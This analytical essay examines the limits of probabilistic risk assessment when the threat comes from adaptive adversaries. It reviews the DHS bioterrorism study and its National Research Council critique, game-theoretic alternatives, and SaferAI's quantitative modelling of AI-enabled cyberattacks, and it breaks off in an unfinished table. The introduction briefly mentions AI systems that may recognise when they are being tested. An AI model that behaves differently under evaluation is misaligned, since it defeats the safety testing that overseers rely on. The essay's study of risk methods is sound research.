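# Intelligent adversaries and the limits of probabilistic risk assessment: from bioterrorism to AI

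## Probabilistic risk assessment and the 2006 bioterrorism study

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complicated system will fail and how much harm the failures will do. An analyst lists the ways the system can fail, estimates the probability and consequences of each, and combines these into an estimate of risk. Engineers developed the method for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. Others applied it to chemical plants, spacecraft and, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, terrorism.

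Terrorism is a harder case, because a terrorist can look at the defences and pick a different plan. Critics argue that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) misleads when the harm comes from this kind of adaptive adversary. The same worry now applies to estimates of how much harm people might do with artificial intelligence (AI), and to tests of AI systems that may be able to tell they are being tested.

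The best documented case is a bioterrorism study that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. A committee of the National Research Council (2008), through which the US National Academies advise the government, reviewed the study in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* and advised against using it. DHS thought the committee had misunderstood the study. Their disagreement is easier to follow if we first look at risk assessment for a nuclear reactor.

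### A pump does not read the assessment

Suppose a cooling pipe at a reactor breaks about once in a hundred years. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The break is the initiating event. An emergency pump should then start, but one time in a hundred it fails. If it does, a backup pump should take over, but one time in twenty that fails. An event tree is a diagram of these successive events, with a probability on every branch. Each route through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities on its branches.

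| What happens after the pipe breaks | Frequency per year | Harm | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency pump starts | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | none | $0 |
| Emergency pump fails, backup starts | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.000095 | $100 million | $9,500 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005 | $10 billion | $50,000 |

The worst scenario occurs once in 200,000 years but still accounts for about 84 per cent of the risk. Accident records can't show this directly, because no reactor has run for 200,000 years, but engineers do have records on the parts. If pumps of this type have failed 50 times in 5,000 starts, one in a hundred is a decent estimate of the chance that the next start will fail. The backup pump gets a higher failure probability because whatever stopped the first pump, such as a flood, may also stop the second. Each probability therefore has to take account of the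 events further up the tree.

The great attraction of PRA is that it can be applied to rare and costly disasters with too few past cases for ordinary statistics. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007), the committee's first look at the DHS study, recommended PRA for these cases. In a presentation, Steve Bennett, who managed the bioterrorism study at DHS, cited a well-known result from the early reactor work that put the chance of complete core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

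The calculation also assumes that hazards do not change in response to the assessment or the safety measures that follow from it. For a reactor, this is so obvious that it is rarely stated. If the operator buys a backup that fails only one time in forty, the worst scenario becomes half as frequent, because the pipe does not start breaking more often in response. Analysts can change one number, hold the rest fixed and calculate how much the purchase reduces the risk. They can do the same for natural disasters. As the National Research Council committee pointed out, the chance of an earthquake of a given strength stays the same when property owners put up quake-resistant buildings.

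### Carrying the method over

In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered periodic assessments of the biological weapons threat. DHS finished the first, its bioterrorism risk assessment (BTRA), in January 2006. The research contractor Battelle did much of the technical work. The assessment was explicitly modeled on reactor studies.

The BTRA covered 28 biological agents. Its event tree had 17 stages, from how often a group attempts an attack, through the choice of target and agent, to whether the defenders detect the release. The National Research Council committee interpreted twelve of those stages as the attacker's decisions and the other five as opportunities for the defenders to intervene or notice. The BTRA assigned probabilities at all 17, treating a terrorist's choice of agent in the same way as the failure of a pump.

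There are no test records of terrorists' choices, so DHS used expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists. *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2008), an outside review that the committee printed as an appendix, describes how this worked for the choice of agent. The tree has 32 points at which a group picks an agent, with 28 branches at each, for a total of 896 probabilities. DHS asked the specialists for only one figure per agent, based on the "known preferences" of terrorists. It reused those figures at all 32 points, putting zero where a combination made no sense and rescaling the others to sum to 1. Washburn worried that the specialists might not all have understood the question in the same way.

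Much depended on their answers. The committee noted that three of the 28 agents together accounted for about 80 per cent of the selection probability.

The specialists supplied a best estimate and a range for each probability, and the software used both. For each agent, it drew a value for every branch from the relevant range, multiplied the values along each path through the tree, and attached a distribution of deaths to each scenario. It did this 500 times per agent, with new draws each time. The smallest agent tree had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928. Given that terrorists used a particular agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands or more.

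The main product was a chart ranking the 28 agents, with a dot for each agent's mean expected deaths and marks for the 5th and 95th percentiles. DHS normalised the figures by dividing them by the total risk from all agents, so the 28 means added up to 1. The chart therefore showed each agent's share of the risk but not how large the total risk was.

### Output or input

The committee's central objection, in the National Research Council's summary, was that for decisions this complicated, the likelihood of a terrorist picking one plan over another "should be an output of analysis, not an input."

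A pump's failure rate can be an input because it comes from maintenance records, outside the model. A terrorist's choice, however, depends on things the model calculates, such as how much harm each plan would do and how likely the defenders are to stop it. The natural order is to calculate those first and derive the choice from them. In the BTRA, specialists were asked to predict the choice at the start. For that to work, they would have had to do the whole calculation in their heads, and the committee "saw no evidence" of analysis at that level.

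In a decision tree, some branches are options for an actor, who picks the one that best serves a goal. A DHS presentation to the committee had treated "event tree" and "decision tree" as synonyms, and the committee replied that the difference was fundamental. It offered three models that calculate the attacker's choice.

The committee also proposed a test. Suppose researchers discover something new about an agent's effects, and DHS completely rewrites its consequence model to match. An attacker who heard about the discovery would presumably reconsider which agent to use, but according to the committee, the selection probabilities in the BTRA would not change at all.

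That is right about the structure of the model, but "not at all" may be too strong. Washburn reported that DHS adjusted the specialists' figures with formulas that involved, among other things, how lethal each agent was. He objected to this too, because a specialist who already knew the lethality would not know how to answer. If those formulas used the revised figures, a discovery would have shifted the probabilities somewhat. But the shift would have followed a fixed rule, and nothing in the model represented an attacker who compares plans.

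The committee ruled out only the "exclusive use" of expert estimates of what terrorists will do. In its summary, the committee allowed such estimates if the experts take all the relevant inputs into account, but called this a daunting task for any specialist.

### The other complaints

The committee had several other criticisms, which are easy to confuse with its central objection about adversaries because they all support the same conclusion. DHS could have fixed all of them without resolving that objection.

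The clearest mathematical error was in the formula for repeated attacks. If a group keeps attacking until someone stops it, and each further attack succeeds with probability p, then the expected number of successful attacks, counting the first, is 1/(1 − p). When p is 0.9, the answer is 10. The committee found that the formula in the BTRA report gives 1.25, and that Battelle's later replacement gives 91. It also doubted that the calculation made sense even with the right formula, because a first attack would change the country so much that analysts would need to re-estimate every probability in the tree.

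The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) conceded the mistake but denied that it mattered. In *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), a reply to a draft of the committee's report, the department's science directorate called the formula a typographical error whose effect disappeared when DHS normalised the results. Even without normalisation, it said, the error changed the risk by a factor of two at most. It attributed the other alleged errors, which concerned how the software sampled probabilities, to misreading. The appeal to normalisation is a little awkward, because that was the step the committee most wanted DHS to drop.

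Normalisation hides changes in absolute risk. If three agents carry risks of 60, 30 and 10, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a new detector cuts all three risks to a third, the shares stay the same. The committee used an example of this kind to argue that the ranking could not guide spending, since it would not show a threefold reduction in deaths. DHS answered that its customers in the White House had asked for relative risk, that it had explained the procedure, and that the procedure could be undone at the "push of a button". On whether DHS had been open about it, the two sides seem to have been addressing different points. DHS had explained that it divided by the total, while the committee was complaining that nobody had told it what the total was.

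Then there was complexity. The committee showed that the ranges around the specialists' probabilities made no difference to the overall odds of harm. If a branch has an uncertain probability with mean E(ξᵢ), and leads to a distribution of harm fᵢ(x), then the overall distribution is

f(x) = Σ E(ξᵢ) fᵢ(x)

and only the means appear in it. A specialist who thinks a branch has either a 10 or a 30 per cent chance, and cannot say which, might as well have answered 20. (As Washburn explained, this works because the software drew the probabilities at different points of the tree independently.) So the committee told DHS to collect single probabilities and save itself the trouble.

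DHS objected that without the ranges, its leaders would have taken a bare ranking as sound. This is a fair point, and it doesn't contradict the algebra. The means determine the probability of harm, but a decision maker may well also want to know how sure the specialists are. Washburn, however, thought the chart's spreads were too narrow because they showed the specialists' uncertainty but left out the variability of attacks, which is largest for contagious diseases.

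At least one of the committee's criticisms may have been misplaced. The committee said the model of how infections spread was more elaborate than the data could support. But according to DHS, the 2006 study used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents, and the committee had been looking at plans for the 2008 edition.

### What the committee did and did not reject

In its final recommendation, the National Research Council said that nobody should base decisions on the BTRA until DHS had corrected the deficiencies, and that nobody should use it in its current form to assess biological, chemical or radioactive threats. The committee unanimously agreed that the country needed an improved version.

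DHS had asked whether another way of handling uncertainty, such as fuzzy logic, might do better. The committee replied that probability theory suits the task and no alternative is needed. It recommended that DHS explore models of terrorists as intelligent adversaries "in addition to using event trees". The heading of the relevant National Research Council chapter calls event trees "alone" insufficient, and the chapter credits them with some real uses, such as showing where uncertainty is high. The committee thus rejected neither PRA nor the use of probabilities for terrorism, though people sometimes remember otherwise.

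The committee was much milder in its interim report, where it called the DHS method "adequate but incomplete" and found the execution mostly in line with accepted practice in reactor and chemical safety. But it already objected that fixed probabilities may be appropriate for nuclear reactors but not for someone who adapts an attack to what the defenders do.

The committee explained the change by saying that it had written the interim report from two days of briefings and had only later studied the full BTRA report. DHS found this hard to accept, because it had sent copies to the chairman and another key member in October 2006, before the interim report came out, and everyone had known how the study handled terrorists' choices since the first meeting that August. DHS has a point about the adversary problem, where the later report mainly treated an old complaint as more serious. Its case is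 weaker on normalisation. DHS was right that the interim report had not treated this as a critical flaw, but the committee had by then described the computation as flawed and warned that it made most decisions about resources difficult.

The draft that DHS saw in January 2008 criticized PRA more strongly than the published summary did. As DHS quoted it, the draft called PRA, "as used in the BTRA", "the wrong framework" for risks that depend on the choices of intelligent adversaries. The published summary omits that phrase and instead describes a "fundamental problem" in representing terrorists' decisions exclusively as random variables. The final chapter also softens the draft's statement that the BTRA "does not consider" intelligent adversaries, saying instead that it "does not properly model" them. In a footnote, the committee acknowledged revising a few statements after the DHS security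 review because readers might misinterpret them.

### The reply from DHS

The change from "consider" to "properly model" matters, because DHS's main defence was that it *had* considered them. By its account, intelligence analysts discussed terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before they gave any probabilities, and they took the likely consequences into account. DHS added that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting in February 2007 that an analyst could fold all of this into a single number. (The two sides do not quite agree on who the experts were. The committee had gathered from the documents that most of them worked for Battelle.)

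If DHS is right and the analysts did this well, the probabilities reflected how terrorists saw their situation in 2006, given the defences at the time. But the probabilities were fixed inputs to the model, so the analysts would have to estimate them again after any new vaccine or detector. DHS's argument therefore supports using the model to estimate risk at one point in time better than it supports using it to compare ways of reducing that risk. Bush's directive had also asked for help with investment decisions.

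DHS also pointed to a second, simpler analysis it had run alongside the event tree, which scored the agents against several criteria and confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities. DHS was annoyed, with some reason, that the committee had given this analysis only three sentences. The agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend heavily on the event tree, but it does not show whether either method would have anticipated an attacker's response to a new defence.

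Finally, DHS asked two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to review the literature and poll leading specialists. The specialists disagreed about PRA, and some thought that an analysis of terrorism risk without it would have serious shortcomings. DHS concluded that using experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst open to scientific debate, and that this did not justify rejecting the whole study. It admitted that the poll was not a full and formal discussion. The list of those polled, in DHS's attachments, includes Vicki Bier, who reviewed the committee's draft for the National Research Council, and John Garrick, who oversaw that review. The Council did not ask its reviewers to endorse the conclusions, so neither was contradicting an earlier endorsement.

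Though irritated, DHS accepted much of the criticism. By its own account, it had corrected the formula for repeated attacks in time for the 2008 BTRA and had added indirect economic losses, environmental damage and harm to agriculture. It kept the results relative, using an improved calculation that Pollock had helped to design. It had also planned and budgeted several projects for fiscal year 2009 to model terrorists' decisions. DHS objected, however, that the committee's models assumed an attacker who always knows which plan will do the most harm. After the final report came out, DHS was more polite in its public statement, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, and promised to take up the recommendations that it found credible and substantiated.

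## Why an attacker's choices are not like component failures

DHS defended its study by saying that its experts had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide. But terrorists may know things that the experts don't. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, built a general argument against PRA for terrorism on this possibility. (Gerald Brown had also helped to write one of the alternative models in the committee's report.)

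Brown and Cox argue that attackers act on their own information, which may differ from the defender's and may even include the defender's risk assessment. They conclude that a defender can protect the wrong things even if its experts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they call 30 per cent likely happen 30 per cent of the time.

Computer security engineers had made a similar distinction long before. Schneier (2001) recalls in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that Anderson and Roger Needham coined the phrase "programming Satan's computer", also the title of their 1995 paper, for the problems these engineers face. Schneier contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", where a program only has to survive random errors and mistakes. A bug that shows up on one input in a billion hardly matters on Murphy's computer, but on Satan's computer an attacker looks for that input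 and then uses it every time.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found that a defence budget should generally be concentrated on the highest-impact sites when the threat is chance, but spread to protect the most vulnerable sites when the threat is a strategic attacker. Here is an example with invented numbers. A disaster would do $10 million of damage at site X or $8 million at site Y, and each of four units of protection cuts the damage at one site by $1 million. If the disaster is a flood with a 70 per cent chance of hitting X and a 30 per cent chance of hitting Y, all four units should go to X, where each saves more on average. But a terrorist would then attack Y and do $8 million of damage. Against the terrorist, it is better to put three units at X and one at Y, which limits the damage to $7 million at either site.

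### Estimates that defeat themselves

In an example from Brown and Cox, a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker gets hold of the ranking. The attacker skips the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard to carry out. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the two attacks the experts ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

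Better experts would not solve this, because any ranking the attacker can read will be wrong. If the experts realise what the attacker is doing and move the middle attack to the top of the list, the attacker will see the new list and pick whatever is now in the middle.

Estimates can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has no idea what will work might try whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. The ranking would then come true even if it had been generated at random. The experts could produce the same ranking in both examples, yet the real risks would be completely different.

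Keeping the assessment secret helps, but the spending that follows from it is harder to hide. In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the committee's report, Brown, Carlyle and Wood argue that taxpayers, and therefore terrorists, can see investments made on a national scale. Secrecy also doesn't stop attackers from gathering information themselves.

### Two targets

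Brown and Cox's main example illustrates this second problem. A terrorist group has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides know at the start that attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. Neither option changes the chance that an attack succeeds. The group cares only about success, so it picks whichever attack is more likely to work.

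A simple PRA predicts that the group will choose B, which implies that B should be heavily defended. This recommendation is correct if the group learns nothing more. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 million lives, compared with 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 million if both targets are lightly defended.

Now suppose the group can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case the group attacks B and succeeds. Otherwise the group turns to A, which works 30 per cent of the time. The expected losses, in millions of lives, are:

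- B heavily defended: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.18
- both lightly defended: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.144

If the group can research both attacks and prefers A when both would work, it attacks A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise gives up. Defending B heavily now leads to 0.3 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.342 million expected deaths, while defending both lightly still leads to 0.144 million, so it is now better to defend both.

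| Expected loss (millions of lives) | Group learns nothing more | Group can research B | Group can research both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend A heavily | 0.6 | 0.612 | 0.45 | 0.612 |
| Defend B heavily | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| Defend both lightly | 0.12 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

The group never reads the assessment or responds to the defences, and the original estimates of 30 and 60 per cent are correct. The mistake is to predict directly from those estimates that the group will attack B.

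Research matters only if it could change the group's choice. If the group could learn only that B's chance was really 40 or 80 per cent, and A's 25 or 35 per cent, it would choose B whatever it found. The defender should then protect B heavily, as the simple PRA recommends.

When the defender does not know what the group can find out, Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, which is the choice that minimizes the largest expected loss across all the probabilities considered possible. Here that means defending both targets lightly, as the last column of the table shows.

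If the group can't learn anything, the robust decision loses an extra 60,000 lives on average. It also doesn't take into account any view the defender has about which case is more likely. Suppose the defender thinks the group is equally likely to be able to research B or to learn nothing. Defending B heavily then has an expected loss of 0.12 million lives, lower than the 0.132 million from defending both.

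Brown and Cox's numbers also don't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the group can research both attacks. They reason that only in that case might the group decide not to attack, but any attack it does make is then certain to succeed. The chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent when the group can research both, compared with 60 per cent when it learns nothing.

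### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Studies of homeland security often use a simpler calculation than a full event tree. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, give the usual threat, vulnerability, consequence formula:

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and C is the harm if it does.

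Brown and Cox object that these three numbers do not tell the defender what will happen after a change in the defences. The formula leaves out how attackers decide, including how long they are willing to wait for a good opportunity. It can also hide who is carrying out the attacks, as in this invented record of past successes:

| | Type A attacks | Type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
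| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks succeed nearly twice as often as type A attacks, for elite and ordinary attackers alike. In the bottom row, type A appears about four times as likely to succeed because the elite attackers mostly choose it. A defender who sees only that row will think type A is more dangerous. If the defender protects against type A and the attackers switch to type B, the attackers' success rate will go up.

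I find one thing odd here.

 

The elite attackers chose type A a thousand times, although type B seems to work far more often for them. Perhaps type B attacks are expensive, or opportunities for them are rare. In that case fewer attackers could switch to type B, and the harm from defending against type A would be smaller than the table suggests.

### A disagreement about probability?

Bennett, who had managed the BTRA, and Ezell and von Winterfeldt, the two analysts DHS had consulted, helped write the 2010 defence of PRA. Its main argument was that all probabilities are conditional on what we know now. Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack from the present defences and the available intelligence, then estimate it again when the defences change. Ezell and colleagues saw "no fundamental difference" between this and conditioning a probability for a natural hazard or a machine. They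 added that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so decision makers should see the old and new estimates side by side.

They also had a good argument for using numbers. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those responsible, had in mind odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, a disagreement they had hidden by not giving a number.

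The two-target example is compatible with most of this. If the defender knows that the group can research B, the right probabilities of attack are 40 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. These are ordinary conditional probabilities, and the defender can calculate them without knowing what the research will show. The simple PRA gets them wrong because it leaves out what the group could learn.

Brown and Cox accept much of this too. They say that analysts can and should model an attacker's future information. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), a reply to a critical letter from Ezell and a colleague, they wrote that PRA's usefulness "depends on how it is done". Ezell had complained that toy examples do not show that Brown and Cox's methods would work on real problems. They answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Both points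 are right, because the examples show that the formula can fail but not that the alternatives will succeed.

The main disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows what the attacker can find out. Ezell thought it obvious that intelligence analysts consider terrorists' knowledge. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. Analysts could still assign a probability, as we can for a coin hidden under someone else's hand, but they may have very little evidence about a terrorist group to justify a number the way we can justify 50 per cent for the coin.

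Brown and Cox thought experts were bad at this. They cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they took to show that political forecasts did slightly worse than random guesses. More encouragingly, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues later pointed out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* that Tetlock and Dan Gardner credited the success of their best forecasters partly to breaking hard questions into easier ones. So the dispute is mostly about how to obtain the probabilities and when to stop relying on them.

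### The alternatives and what they cost

Ezell and colleagues concluded that no single model is enough for terrorism risk. The alternatives do all have costs.

The simplest model is a decision tree from the attacker's side. In the version the National Research Council committee printed, the terrorists make every choice to maximize expected damage, while the defender's actions remain uncertain events. DHS could have reused much of its existing work and run the model on commercial software. But the model drops the stage for how often groups attack, so it estimates how bad an attack would be but not how likely one is.

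In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010), Parnell, Smith and Moxley added the defender's decisions before and after the attack, and tried the model on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data. In a Newswise press release, *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell said that treating attackers' decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may understate the risks. The three researchers still favored using PRA to estimate attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the consequences of attacks.

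The defender-attacker-defender model in the appendix by Brown and colleagues goes further. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment has made available. In simplified form, the model solves

min over defences d, max over attacks a, min over responses m: [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

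Their small example has three possible attacks and a defender with a budget of 3. With no investment, every attack does 10 units of damage. A defence costing 2 still leaves a worst case of 9 after mitigation. A defence costing 3 reduces the damage from the three attacks to 6, 8 and 7, and makes two responses possible. One response takes 1 unit off both attack 2 and attack 3, and the other takes 2 units off attack 2 alone. If the defender divides the effort equally between them, attacks 2 and 3 both do 6.5 units of damage, which is the lowest worst case any division can achieve. The attacker's best strategy is to choose attack 2 or 3 with equal probability.

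The attack probabilities are now an output, as the committee wanted. But they describe an ideal attacker's best strategy and don't forecast what a real group will do. DHS's objection to an all-knowing attacker applies here. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model overstates the attacker's abilities. The committee thought this was prudent, because an attacker with other aims or less skill would do less damage than the model predicts.

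That makes sense if the goal is an upper limit on the damage. It is less convincing as a guide to spending, because preparing for the worst attack may leave too little money to prepare for an attack that a less knowledgeable group is much more likely to try. Brown and colleagues say that more than a hundred infrastructure studies done at the Naval Postgraduate School support their approach. The studies are good evidence that analysts can build and solve such models, but weaker evidence that terrorists behave like the attackers in them.

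Adversarial risk analysis tries to avoid assuming that the attacker knows everything. The analyst models the attacker's decision from the attacker's point of view, using probability distributions for the aims and beliefs that the defender is unsure about. A computer draws one set of aims and beliefs from these distributions, works out the attacker's best choice, and repeats this many times. The analyst then uses the share of draws in which the attacker chooses a plan as the probability of that plan.

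Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, illustrate this with a decision about whether to put undercover marshals on all US flights. The defender thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of facing one type of terrorist and a 20 per cent chance of facing another. In 10,000 draws for each, the first type attempts a hijacking 84 per cent of the time and the second 39 per cent, so the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39, or about 75 per cent. On the defender's scale of 0 to 100, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them 45.9. With these values, marshals are the better choice if the probability of an attempt is above about 31 per cent, so the estimate could be far off without changing the decision.

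Modelling the attacker's decision requires many extra judgments, some of them strange. The terrorists' choice depends on whether they expect marshals, which depends on what they think the defender expects them to do, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain until the defender has no more information, then use a deliberately uninformative distribution and check whether the answer depends on it. They also assume that attackers maximise expected utility. *Modeling Adversaries in Counterterrorism Decisions Using Prospect Theory* replaces this assumption with a psychological model, because experiments show that people depart from expected utility in specific ways, such as giving extra weight to losses.

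The method can at least show how a defence changes the chance of an attack. In one example from Ríos Insua and colleagues, defending a target lowers that chance from 92 to 43 per cent. They also argue that the method usually gives more precise estimates than asking experts directly, unless the experts' direct information is very precise. Their comparison does not establish this. They report a variance of about 0.056 for direct estimates and 0.000022 for their own method, but the smaller figure measures only simulation noise. With 10,000 draws and an estimated probability of two-thirds, the variance is (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000, or 0.000022. More draws would reduce it further, even if the experts were completely wrong about the attacker.

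*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compared event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods on the same problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. It found that directly estimating the probabilities of an attacker's decisions is complex, especially when the attacker adapts. Adversary models helped break the task into parts and showed how the risk shifts when the defences change. This supports the committee's view of what expert estimates leave out, but the problem was illustrative, so the comparison doesn't establish which method would best predict real attacks.

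Another option is to stop estimating the probability of an attack. Nuclear regulators do this for sabotage by specifying a group of attackers, including its size, skills and equipment, and requiring the plant to be able to stop it. This specification, called a design-basis threat, gives the operator a clear standard, but regulators still have to choose which attackers to specify. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory calls this choice very difficult and often intractable when an adversary controls the threat. A plant that meets the standard may still be vulnerable to a stronger group, and the standard doesn't include an estimate of how likely such a group is to attack.

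## Estimating the risk that people misuse AI

AI companies mostly manage misuse by testing what their systems can do and adding safeguards if a system has a dangerous ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, argues that these tests measure only a source of risk. It proposes a version of PRA to estimate the harm itself, as the nuclear industry does.

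*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the results when SaferAI and outside specialists tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. They wanted to estimate uplift, which is how much AI increases an attacker's capability or the expected harm. Cybercrime is a better subject for this than bioterrorism because it happens all the time, so there are at least some records to start from.

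### From a test score to a sum of money

Each of the nine models starts with a scenario that specifies the type of attacker, target and attack. In one, a gang of about ten criminals uses ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. In another, state hackers sabotage a large electricity company. There are 560 possible combinations, so the modellers picked scenarios that were realistic, had often happened before and seemed likely to get worse with AI.

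The expected harm per year in a scenario is

Risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modellers first estimate how much harm people would cause without AI, using past incidents and published statistics. As an invented example, if 200 gangs each made 5 attempts a year, succeeded 4 per cent of the time and did $500,000 of damage per success, they would cause $20 million of harm a year.

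The modellers also calculate the chance of success by multiplying probabilities, as in the reactor example. They divide an attack into steps that must all succeed, and estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it does. Three steps with chances of 80, 50 and 10 per cent would give the 4 per cent above.

SaferAI then estimated how AI changes these numbers, using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Experts estimated what each number in the model would be if attackers had full access to a hypothetical AI system, given that a particular benchmark task was the hardest it could do. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

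This is a lot of work. The small-company ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 of these estimates, discuss them with the others and then make them all again. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, it had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

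Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to get a distribution of yearly harm. Because the factors are multiplied, small increases in several of them can produce a large increase in harm. If AI raised the invented figures to 250 gangs, 6 attempts, a 6 per cent chance of success and $600,000 of damage, no single figure would rise by more than half, but the harm would rise from $20 million to $54 million.

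### What the nine models found

The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for amateur criminals who send fraudulent emails. Expected harm was higher still with a hypothetical AI system that could solve both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

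Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The AI estimators thought that the tools of the time might get in skilled attackers' way. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, they used a distribution with mean

(a + 4m + b)/6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a highest of 200. Its mean is 40. If an AI estimator then answers 5, 12 and 25, the most likely value has gone up, but the mean has dropped to 13. The AI estimators often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, so at least part of the apparent fall in harm came from how they expressed uncertainty.

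SaferAI could compare human and AI estimates only for ransomware attacks on small companies. The two sets of probabilities differed by no more than 6 per cent on average. The AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. Because these differences compound, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the AI's. The other eight risk models, which relied on AI estimates, may therefore underestimate the risk, although nobody knows whether the humans were right.

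The human experts' estimates had problems too. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually be less certain, but some gave ranges that hardly reflected this. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline, since their figure with AI was a third of their figure without it. The experts were also less certain about more capable AI systems. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and AI has advanced a great deal since October 2025.

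### Where the attacker's choice goes in

The National Research Council wanted the attacker's choice to be an output of the analysis. In SaferAI's models it is an input, and a more rigid one than in the BTRA, which had branches for different targets and weapons. The target and general method are fixed by the scenario before estimation begins, although the models allow some choice between techniques within a step.

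Experts can account for some adaptation in their estimates. SaferAI asks them to consider newcomers whom AI might tempt to try an attack when they estimate the number of attackers at a given level of AI ability. DHS made a similar defence, that its analysts had already considered what terrorists want. But the estimated number of attackers does not depend on anything the model calculates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that more people would probably try an attack if it were more likely to succeed, and that they do not model this link. They also advise modellers to avoid steps whose outcome would change what the attacker does next.

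Some scenarios come in pairs, with the same type of attacker and either a small or a large target, to see whether AI lets attackers move to larger targets. In the ransomware models, AI increased the number of attackers going after small companies but had little effect on the number going after large ones. In the infrastructure models, the number of attackers rose more for large targets. These pairs are the closest the nine models come to representing substitution, but each scenario is modeled separately, so an attacker who moves to a large target is still counted in the estimate for small ones.

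The models also hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They leave out the safeguards on AI systems because Murray and colleagues think determined attackers can get past most of them.

Both ransomware scenarios in the cyber study, for example, involve criminals who steal a company's data and lock its files. But Cl0p, one of the groups listed as a historical example for large companies, now increasingly steals data without locking files. Murray and colleagues conclude that modellers will have to keep updating and replacing their models. That would correct the estimates after attackers have changed their methods, but a defender deciding what to buy needs to know how those methods will change.

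### When attackers switch

In an invented example, 80 of 100 attackers use route 1, which works 10 per cent of the time, and the other 20 use route 2, which works 6 per cent of the time. A narrow safeguard cuts the success rate on route 1 to 1 per cent, and a broad safeguard halves the rate on both routes.

| | Successes by route 1 | Successes by route 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
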